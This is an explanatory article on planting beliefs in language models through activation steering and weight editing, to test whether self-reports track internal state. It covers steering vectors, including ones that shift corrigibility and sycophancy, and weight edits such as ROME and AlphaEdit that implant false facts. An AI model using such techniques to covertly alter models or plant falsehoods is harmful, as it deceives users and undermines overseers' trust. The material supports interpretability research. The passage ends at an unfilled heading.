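# Planting beliefs with activation edits to test whether a language model's self-reports track its internal state

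## What is a planted-belief test, and why not simply ask the model?

A planted-belief test checks whether a large language model's statements about itself depend on its internal state. Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. The experimenter edits the model's internal activity while it runs, planting a state intended to act as a particular belief, such as that it is raining where the user is. The experimenter then asks the model what it believes, how sure it is, or why it answered as it did. Researchers call the answers self-reports. Normally, nobody can check a self-report against an independent record of the state it describes. The edit provides such a record because the experimenter chose which state to plant.

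### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, a layer computes an update from the lists at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to that position's list. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

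An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries, so each activation is a point in 1,600-dimensional space. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, stay the same across texts. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so anything an experimenter adds at one layer stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it.

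### Making and adding a steering vector

Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. The usual way to find such a direction is subtraction:

v = (mean activation on prompts with the property) − (mean activation on prompts without it)

The result is a steering vector. To use it, the experimenter picks a layer and adds a multiple of v to the activation h while the model reads some new text:

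h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose activations had only three entries and the property was rain. Two prompts about a rainy day give (2, 0, 5) and (4, 2, 3), with mean (3, 1, 4). The same prompts rewritten for a dry day give (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1), with mean (2, 1, 1). So v = (1, 0, 3). The middle entry varied from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to rain, and its means cancel. The model then reads a sentence unrelated to the weather, and its activation is h = (0, 2, 1). With α = 2, the edited activation is (2, 2, 7), and with α = −1, it is (−1, 2, −2).

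Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made each vector from a single pair of prompts. Adding a "Love" minus "Hate" vector made a model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. In Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding their vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction by developers) at strength α = 1 raised the average probability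 of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45.

Experimenters need to choose the strength of the edit carefully. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of open-ended text fell at larger multipliers, and a strong enough edit produces activations unlike any that ordinary text produces. Edits of equal strength can also produce different states. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, plain addition ignores how much of the property is already there, so an activation that already leaned towards rain ends up further in that direction than one that did not.

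### Why asking is not enough

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including a great deal about their own minds. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, argued that a model's statement "I am in pain" is therefore little evidence that it is in pain. After this training, developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and raters may reward or discourage particular claims the model makes about itself. A denial of inner states can come from these ratings as easily as a claim to have them can come from the training text.

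Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, the last of which included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Other parts of the answer are harder to check. The answer also mentions choosing a simple AABB rhyme scheme, and the poem does rhyme that way, but anyone who had read the poem could have written the same line.

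True reports have the same problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The model may say this only because its training included the description, and the same training would probably have produced the same sentence in a model with a different architecture. Comparisons of self-reports with measured quantities are also discouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a study in which Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

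Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often confabulate too, giving fluent explanations of their behaviour that are not based on its actual causes.

These reports do not depend on the model's internal state, or at least have not been shown to. A self-report tracks a state only if the report would have been different had the state been different. Lindsey calls this condition grounding. Comșa and Shanahan ask for something similar, a causal process that runs from the internal state to the report.

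How a model arrives at its report also matters. In another example, Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks the next token, was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote something about relentless hordes and quivering scents and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the answer through the sentence. But later work by Song and colleagues, described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), found that such answers follow the style of the text and not the actual setting. Anyone reading the sentence could make the same guess. Lindsey therefore excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output. This stricter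 rule is more useful here, because such reports add nothing to the transcript.

Measuring a state without changing it has a similar problem. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and showed that the model could learn to predict the group from examples in its prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined the result in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. For one version of the task, simple classifiers given only the numbers entering the first layer did at least as well as the model. For another, Singh and colleagues replaced the grouping with an arbitrary one, unrelated to what the sentences meant, and the model's accuracy dropped nearly to that of always guessing the more common group. The model may therefore have predicted the group from the sentences alone. An activation edit avoids this problem because it changes the state while the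 prompt stays the same.

Retraining a model to change its state makes for a weaker test than editing its activations. If developers train a model to make risky choices and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, training may have taught it the choices and the description separately. The description would then be accurate without depending on the disposition, which Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing. According to *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong forum post, Morris and Plunkett judged that adding a concept to the activations rules out causal bypassing more effectively than other designs.

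### The test in four steps

With the rain vector, a test would go as follows.

1. Plant the state: add the vector while the model reads a prompt that does not mention the weather.
2. Verify the state by some means other than the report: ask what to pack for a walk, for instance, and see whether an umbrella appears.
3. Ask the model about itself: does it take the weather to be wet or dry, and how sure is it?
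4. Compare the answers with those from unedited runs and from runs with the wrong edit, such as a vector for trains at the same strength.

Without the second step, an edit that had no effect looks like a failure of self-knowledge. When Panickssery and colleagues added their vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the same 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of rising. If someone had asked that model whether it felt drawn to flattery and it had said no, its answer would not have been evidence against its self-knowledge.

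Verification can also be circular. It often uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The crudest probe for rain multiplies an activation by v entry by entry and adds up the products. For h = (0, 2, 1) the score is 3, and for the edited activation (2, 2, 7) it is 23. The edit guarantees this rise of 20, because adding αv always raises the score by α times the squared length of v, here 2 × 10, whatever the later layers do with the change. Better evidence comes from behaviour that played no part in making the vector, or from a probe at a later layer trained on separate data.

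The wording of the question also matters. If an edit pushes a model towards the word "love" and someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce the word. Lindsey instead asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Answering yes doesn't involve the planted word, so the model has to do more with the injected state than output that word. Lindsey also counted a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because a later report could have been based on the model's own answer.

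The table sets out what each outcome could mean.

| Planted state | Does the model report it? | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | The report tracks the state; or the model says yes to most things; or the edit pushed out the right words directly |
| Present | No | The model cannot report the state; or it has a trained habit of denial; or the edit was too weak |
| Absent | Yes | Confabulation, or a general lean towards yes |
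| Absent | No | A correct denial; or the model says no to everything |

The result in each row has more than one possible explanation, so the evidence comes from comparing rows. If a model reports rain in 60 of 100 edited runs and 55 of 100 unedited runs, its reports contain almost no information about the edit. A second model that reports rain in 30 of 100 edited runs and in no unedited runs misses most cases, but its reports do carry information about the edit. If the second model also reports rain in 28 of 100 runs when the train vector is used instead, its reports respond to being edited and hardly at all to rain.

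Lindsey ran controls with no injection, with random vectors, and with the same concept vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The last control tests for yes-bias, a general rise in yes answers regardless of the question. Later, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) compared injections at different positions in the text, and Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the concept injected and the concept recovered from the model. Mutual information is zero when the two are unrelated, as when a model detects a disturbance but cannot identify the concept, and about 3.2 bits when they match perfectly and the nine concepts are equally common.

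The comparison must also fit the exact claim in the model's report. Singh and colleagues note that a design with only normal and edited runs cannot show whether a model has detected that someone altered its activations or only that its state is out of the ordinary, because both are true in every edited run and in no normal one. They therefore added runs in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept.

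### Where the method came from

The idea joins two lines of work. One began with questions about AI welfare. Perez and Long wanted to know whether self-reports could be evidence that a system has experiences or desires. They proposed training models on questions about themselves whose answers people already know, such as which kinds of input they accept or how accurate they are on a topic. They also proposed checking reports against the model's internals, but recognized that the true answers to questions about internal processes were hard to get and would require better tools. Comșa and Shanahan later supplied the causal definition of an introspective report. In their temperature example, they also varied the state in question, but by changing a setting outside the network rather than editing activations.

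The other line of research was about control. By 2016, researchers had shown that moving an image generator's internal numbers in one direction could add a smile to a face. In 2023, Turner and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues applied simple versions of the technique to language models, to change what the models wrote rather than to test their self-knowledge.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced concept injection in the first version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). For each of 50 words, he recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered a question about injected thoughts. The best models noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. Shiller (2026),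 in *LLM Introspection*, calls the picture after a year of follow-up work "fairly messy".

Lindsey's vectors represented concepts such as dust, poetry and secrecy. These concepts are neither true nor false, and a model can think about dust without believing that anything is dusty. To plant a belief, an edit must also make the model take a claim to be true.

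## When does an activation edit create a belief?

Suppose an experimenter wants to give a language model the false belief that Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital of Australia. The experimenter adds a steering vector and asks for the capital, and the model answers "Sydney". Several changes inside the model could produce that answer, and most of them would not create a belief.

### Four things an edit might produce

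An activation edit may activate a concept without creating a belief, as Lindsey's vectors for dust and poetry did. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention loaves and ovens, and one for Sydney makes it more likely to mention harbours, beaches and the city's name in answer to almost any question about Australia.

An edit can also push a model towards certain words, such as "yes" or "true", whatever the topic. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes such a case, in which experimenters made a steering vector from answers that claimed consciousness and answers that denied it, then added it to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. With the vector added, ratings for having feelings and other mental attributes moved about as far as ratings for absurd attributes that have nothing to do with minds, such as holding a passport. The experimenters concluded that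 the vector was not specific to consciousness and drew no other conclusions from the runs.

A more useful kind of edit changes a value that later computation uses. When asked how far Australia's capital is from Melbourne, a model may first retrieve the capital and then work out the distance. Replacing the retrieved city with another would change the distance the model gives, and it would also change the answers to other questions that depend on the capital, in different ways.

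An activation edit may not give the model a new belief, because models also compute with values that they do not take to be true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer blue when the question is about Anna and red when it is about the world. Steele and colleagues traced this to two separate mechanisms, a slot that holds a colour and a router that selects whose view the question is about. When they moved the slot's contents between Anna's side and the world's side, in either direction, the answer moved 87% to 95% of the way in three models. The slot therefore seems to carry no label for whose view the colour belongs to. If models handle capital cities in the same way, an edit that writes "Sydney" into such a slot supplies only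 a city, and the rest of the model determines whether it is treated as a fact or as someone's mistaken belief.

A belief needs the last step as well: the model must treat the proposition that Sydney is the capital as true.

### Four standards, applied to Sydney

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for deciding when something inside a model is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They were looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark to work out what to write. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to speak of belief.

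Accuracy means that on questions the model ought to get right, the representation mostly matches the facts. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. But accuracy is not enough, because in any practical set of test sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. For example, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read truth from activations, using sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann, in earlier work, added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that they had learned to read something other than truth.

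Because the Sydney edit plants a false claim, accuracy has to apply to the representation that the edit targets, not to the claim itself. Before the edit, this representation should separate true from false claims about capitals in general. Afterwards, it should mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true and mark the claims about Paris and Tokyo as it did before.

Coherence requires the model's answers to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a question is reworded. A model that treats Sydney as Australia's capital should reject "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". It should accept "Sydney is the capital of Australia and Paris is the capital of France", and it should give the same answers when asked in French.

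Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that one decoding method works for both the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard on practical grounds, since without it nobody could decode what a model believes on a subject where the right answer is unknown. For edits, the standard suggests that the procedure that plants the belief about Sydney should also be able to plant a false boiling point for water. If it works only for Sydney, the vector may just represent Sydney.

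The standard of use concerns what the model does with the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. The Sydney edit should have similar effects on questions that do not ask for the capital:

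| Question | Unedited model | Model with only a push towards "Sydney" | Model that takes Sydney for the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| What is the largest Australian city that is not the capital? | Sydney | Sydney | Melbourne |
| How far is Australia's capital from Melbourne in a straight line? | About 470 km | About 470 km | About 710 km |
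| Is Australia's capital on the coast? | No | No | Yes |
| What is the capital of New Zealand? | Wellington | Wellington, or Sydney if the push is strong | Wellington |

The question about the largest other city is the most informative. A belief that Sydney is the capital should make the model avoid the word "Sydney" there, whereas an active concept or a push towards the word would make "Sydney" more likely. The question about New Zealand checks whether the edit has spread to claims it should not affect.

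It is harder to say how far the change must spread to related beliefs. The model has also learned that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, but a person who is mistaken about the capital might know this too and never have connected the two. Herrmann and Levinstein set no thresholds. Researchers who implant facts by training have turned the question into a measurement they call belief depth.

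Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since tested real models against the standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The probes were highly accurate in large models, and steering along their directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data. These results make it plausible that capable models have something a belief edit could change, although a direction could also change behaviour just by making certain words more likely.

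### Do models have determinate beliefs at all?

Some critics think language models have no beliefs for such an edit to change. Shanahan (2022) argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, and tracking the truth often helped them do so. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

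A harder objection is that even if a model has beliefs, there may be no fact about which ones it has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many propositions could describe the same belief, and that perhaps nothing settles which of them a believer holds. The same is true of people and animals, but observers have more evidence about them. A hungry animal's aims are fairly clear, and its movements show what it believes about its surroundings. A language model's aims and beliefs are both uncertain. For a purely conversational model, there is also no clear distinction between acting and speaking. If it asserts one thing and later contradicts it, there may be no further behaviour to show which statement was sincere.

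The usual reply is functional. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes interpretationism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs and desires roughly when assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Not all philosophers accept this view, but *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar, cautious use of belief talk for language models, arguing that belief, unlike consciousness, can be understood without strong metaphysical assumptions. On this approach, the exact wording of a belief may remain open as long as attributing the belief predicts what the model will do.

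In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the functional reply experimentally. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probability estimates, some decisions, such as whether to test a patient, and some bets at stated odds. They then inferred the model's degree of belief in each case by fitting a single number between 0 and 1, and required the chance of each decision to change steadily with that number.

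Smolin and Wilder found that a single number, representing a belief, predicted the answers of highly capable models well. After inferring the belief from some of a model's answers, they could rank the remaining answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons, and a second number brought no detectable improvement. One number could not predict the answers if they came from unrelated habits. Less capable models scored much lower, so their answers may still come from such habits. This matters for activation edits because many use small models, which researchers can run themselves. The method also suggests a demanding test of an edit, which is whether the planted belief moves all 16 answers together, as a change in that one number would.

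Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs change as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one running instance instead of to the model in general. An activation edit creates this situation deliberately, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the model still answers "Canberra" in every other conversation.

The functional reply does not make beliefs easy to measure. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but warn that the usual techniques for measuring them may not track the truth. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that matching internal directions to beliefs is too fragile without grounding in behaviour. In a planted-belief test, that behaviour cannot include the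 model's self-report, so the evidence has to come from how the model handles distances and coastlines.

### From game boards to a hidden bit

The best-known early evidence that a model can compute from an edited value came from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, researchers decoded the board from the model's activations, then edited those activations to match a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

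The original Othello probes were nonlinear, so it was unclear whether the model or the probe had worked out the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that these probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained model and 1.7% on the trained one, while linear probes did little better than chance. Later researchers found that linear probes and edits also work if they label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out which discs have turned over. A linear probe with the "mine" and "yours" labels recovered 92% of the information beyond that baseline. The original finding has held up well, though better with these labels than with black and white.

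In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) wanted a sharper test of whether an edit changes a state rather than an answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Every state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The rules come from two eight-element mathematical groups, the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8.

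The elements of Q8 are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. We can treat the letter as visible and the sign as a hidden bit. Multiplying i by j gives k, but multiplying j by i gives −k. Because the sign depends on the order of the moves, a model that only counts moves cannot get it right.

Now suppose the current state is k and an edit flips the hidden bit, changing the state to −k. If the model computes from the edited state, the rule determines what it should write after every possible move. Multiplying by i on the left should give i × (−k) = j, instead of the −j it would have given without the edit. Multiplying by j on the left should give −i instead of i.

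Shih and colleagues first averaged the activations for each state at the token where the hidden bit appears. At layer 12, they then shifted the activation from the average for the actual state towards the average for the state with the opposite bit, changing it only within 16 directions of a 3,584-dimensional space. They left the text unchanged, so the model's own notes still contained the original bit while its activations at that position had the opposite one.

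The next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of trials for Q8 and 91% for D8. Control edits with the same number of dimensions, in random directions or in directions outside the chosen set, produced a match in about 2%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing because the model still computes from the original state after a control edit, and in these trials the original state always leads to the other bit.

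An edit that pushed the model towards a particular symbol might explain some of these matches. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. In the example above, −k followed by i calls for a plus and −k followed by j calls for a minus, so pushing towards the same symbol each time couldn't produce both correct answers. The model gave the bit for the actual move more often than the bit for the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

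Another control used an activation copied from a real occurrence of the desired state in a different sequence, where the next step had produced a conflicting bit. If the copied activation had carried over its old continuation, the model would have repeated that bit. The model instead followed the current move in 80% of trials in Q8 and 90% in D8.

The results replicated in Mistral-7B, a model from another family. The next bit matched the edited state in 93% of trials for Q8 and 94% for D8, and the gaps in the two controls were between 84 and 89 points. The edit also worked when Qwen wrote its own notes. In runs where the notes were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time for Q8 and 85% for D8. However, the immediate effect in Q8 was 66%, below the 70% threshold Shih and colleagues had set.

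The editable state, which Shih and colleagues call a register, came from training the model to write its state down. They also tested the original Qwen model and a version that had learned from the same moves and final answers but had never practised writing the intermediate states. Both stayed at chance. An ordinary chatbot may have no comparable place where it stores a fact such as the capital of Australia, and if it does, an experimenter still has to find it.

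This is strong evidence for a usable state, and it meets the standard of use about as strictly as any experiment could. It is less clear whether to call the state a belief. The state is a single bit in an artificial task, so there are no rewordings or other subjects on which to test coherence and uniformity.

### The same answer without the same state

Shih and colleagues then applied their approach to function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task such as translating into Spanish. To make one, researchers give the model a prompt with ten worked examples followed by a question. They also prepare a shuffled prompt that pairs the same answers with the wrong inputs, so the examples no longer show the task. They then find the attention heads whose outputs, when copied into the shuffled prompt, most help the model recover the right answer. They average these heads'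 outputs on correct prompts to get the function vector.

One natural explanation for why a function vector works is that it recreates the activation the model would have had with proper examples. If so, copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should also work, and so should a function vector scaled to the size of the difference between the two prompts' activations. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model, with Qwen2.5-7B changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translating from English to Spanish. As a reference, they copied in the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later layer, which led both models to the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the other effects as fractions of this reference effect.

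| Change at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector for a different task, same working size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same working size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

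Both predictions failed. The vectors that changed answers were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the vector for the right task. The effect was more specific to the right task in Llama, but the successful edit was still very different from the activation that good examples produce at that layer.

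Two further experiments make the vector look less like a task state. When Shih and colleagues added the vector and then subtracted it a few layers later, its specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not converted it into something that could persist without the vector. When they changed which of two arbitrary labels counted as the right answer, the unedited models mostly followed the change, but the vector's effect did not reverse.

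The most direct comparison comes from the Q8 task, where the researchers knew what a real change of state looks like. They built a function vector for the task, and it produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80%. However, 87% to 94% of the vector's squared length lay outside the directions that held the hidden bit, a difference between the two edits that outputs alone might not reveal.

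A changed answer therefore does not prove a changed state, and anyone who claims that a steering vector planted a belief needs evidence beyond the answer the vector was built to produce. But the experiment does not show that steering never creates such a state. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they edited only the last token, so a natural task state could exist at other positions or form in later layers. They also tested only two sizes of vector, so the experiment does not establish how large an edit must be to work.

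### What became of truth directions

Editing activations along a truth direction would plant a belief more directly, since it should change whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found candidate directions by subtracting average activations on false statements from those on true ones. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, moved its activations from the true side to the false side or back, and measured the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports their conclusion that the directions were highly causal.

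That result shows that later layers respond to the direction. But it doesn't rule out that the edit only pushes the output toward one answer, because the edit and the question both concern the difference between "True" and "False". A model that had stopped believing that Paris is in France should also plan a trip to France differently.

Later work has weakened the case for a single truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions differ between layers, emerge in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones, and change with the prompt's instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found some directions that separate true from false across many subjects and others that work for only one.

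When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along the specialised directions, the model's odds of preferring correct over incorrect answers to factual questions rose by about 5% on average. Pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can read, while only the specialised parts affect what the model writes. For the Sydney edit, the direction that best detects truth could therefore be the wrong one to push, and effects of this size would rarely change the model's answer from Canberra to Sydney.

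### Whether a planted belief holds under new evidence

Beliefs also have to respond to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether their standards should cover how a belief changes over time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a way to measure it with coin tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and has seen k heads in n tosses expects heads next with probability

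p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5 for the probability of heads. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51. Li and colleagues define a belief's content as the current prediction, and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction counts for.

One experiment used a steering vector made from the difference in activations between coin-toss records with 75% and 25% heads, added once at the end of a record the model was reading. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the predicted next toss as much as the real difference between the records did. After the models read sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the planted difference remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% of the difference between real records. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town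 library, left the planted difference in place, so the reduction came from the new evidence rather than the extra text.

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of their evidence and instead re-read the text each time they make a prediction. If so, the edit fails because the text contains no tosses to support it. In contrast, a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept 40% of the planted difference when the vector was written at sixteen positions, compared with 29% for real records. This would fit the explanation, since most of its layers carry a running internal state forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. But the model is also newer, and Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of its architecture from that of its being newer.

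In the two small models, adding the vector once plants a prediction that contrary evidence removes too easily. If the experimenter instead adds it at every position, the prediction persists no matter how many tosses contradict it.

In the same experiment, the single edit changed the two small models' predictions for the next toss but hardly changed their answers when Li and colleagues asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. A real record of 64 tosses also hardly moved Llama's answer to that question, and moved Qwen's only a little, so the edit's small effect on these answers is weak evidence that the models failed to report a planted belief.

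## Do facts implanted by editing weights or by training give a firmer ground truth?

An activation edit lasts only while someone applies it, but a change to the weights persists across conversations. Researchers can change the weights by finding where the model stores a fact and overwriting it, or by training the model on text that presents a different fact as true.

### Overwriting a stored fact

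*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) first looked for where GPT-2-XL retrieves facts. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the input for "Space Needle", and the model usually fails. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the model then predicts "Seattle", that activation carries information the model needs.

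Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately.

Meng and colleagues treated one weight matrix W in such a module as a memory that turns keys into values, so that Wk = v. The key k is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and the value v carries what the model knows about it. Their editing method, ROME, moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

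1. Find the key by averaging the module's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over about 50 short, random lead-ins.
2. Search for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key retrieves the new value.

In its simplest form, the third step is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose keys had two entries, values had one, and W was (2, 0). If the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), its value is 2. To raise the value to 4, the formula adds (1, 1), which makes W (3, 1). Another landmark, with the key (1, 0), also had the value 2, and the edit unintentionally changes it to 3. ROME's full formula reduces this interference but doesn't eliminate it.

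The damage to other knowledge builds up over many edits, even with MEMIT, a successor that spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows only changes that preserve the values retrieved by the keys of protected facts. In the example, this means changing only the second entry of W, which gives (2, 2). The Space Needle then gets the value 4, and the other landmark stays at 2. In a real model, AlphaEdit estimates the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and confines its changes to directions that those keys barely use.

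After 2,000 edits to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same figure for AlphaEdit. They also found that its performance held steady through 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and its advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families.

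Fang and colleagues found that the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases on the prompt used for the edit, and in 94.2% on rewordings of it. These results are weak evidence of belief, because a model could pass both tests without drawing any conclusions from the new fact.

### Why the consequences stay the same

A new fact requires other facts to change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these changes ripple effects. For example, if Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. If Rome is in France, the Colosseum is in France too.

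ROME and its successors have no step that makes these changes. They test only the edited fact when searching for a new value, and they apply the edit to only one subject's key. An edit that makes Sydney the capital of Australia changes what the model retrieves at the word "Australia", but the model may still describe Canberra as Australia's capital because retrieval at "Canberra" depends on a different key.

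Cohen and colleagues built a test set of 5,000 edits to measure this. One edit gives the musician Prince a fictional brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Nicholas's brother. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the model should include Nicholas when asked for the siblings of the label's founder. It should still know Prince's mother and his real sister. The team tried three editing methods on five models and found that the methods changed the chosen fact but often missed its consequences. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits but still left many errors. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later attempt to make edits spread to related facts, still describes logical consequences as the hardest category.

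This is a serious weakness for a self-report test. If an edited model names Sydney as the capital when asked about Australia but Canberra when asked about Canberra, it has no single belief to report. If it then reports believing that Canberra is the capital, the experimenter cannot tell whether the report failed to reflect the edited state or correctly reflected the rest of the model.

### Training on documents from a false world

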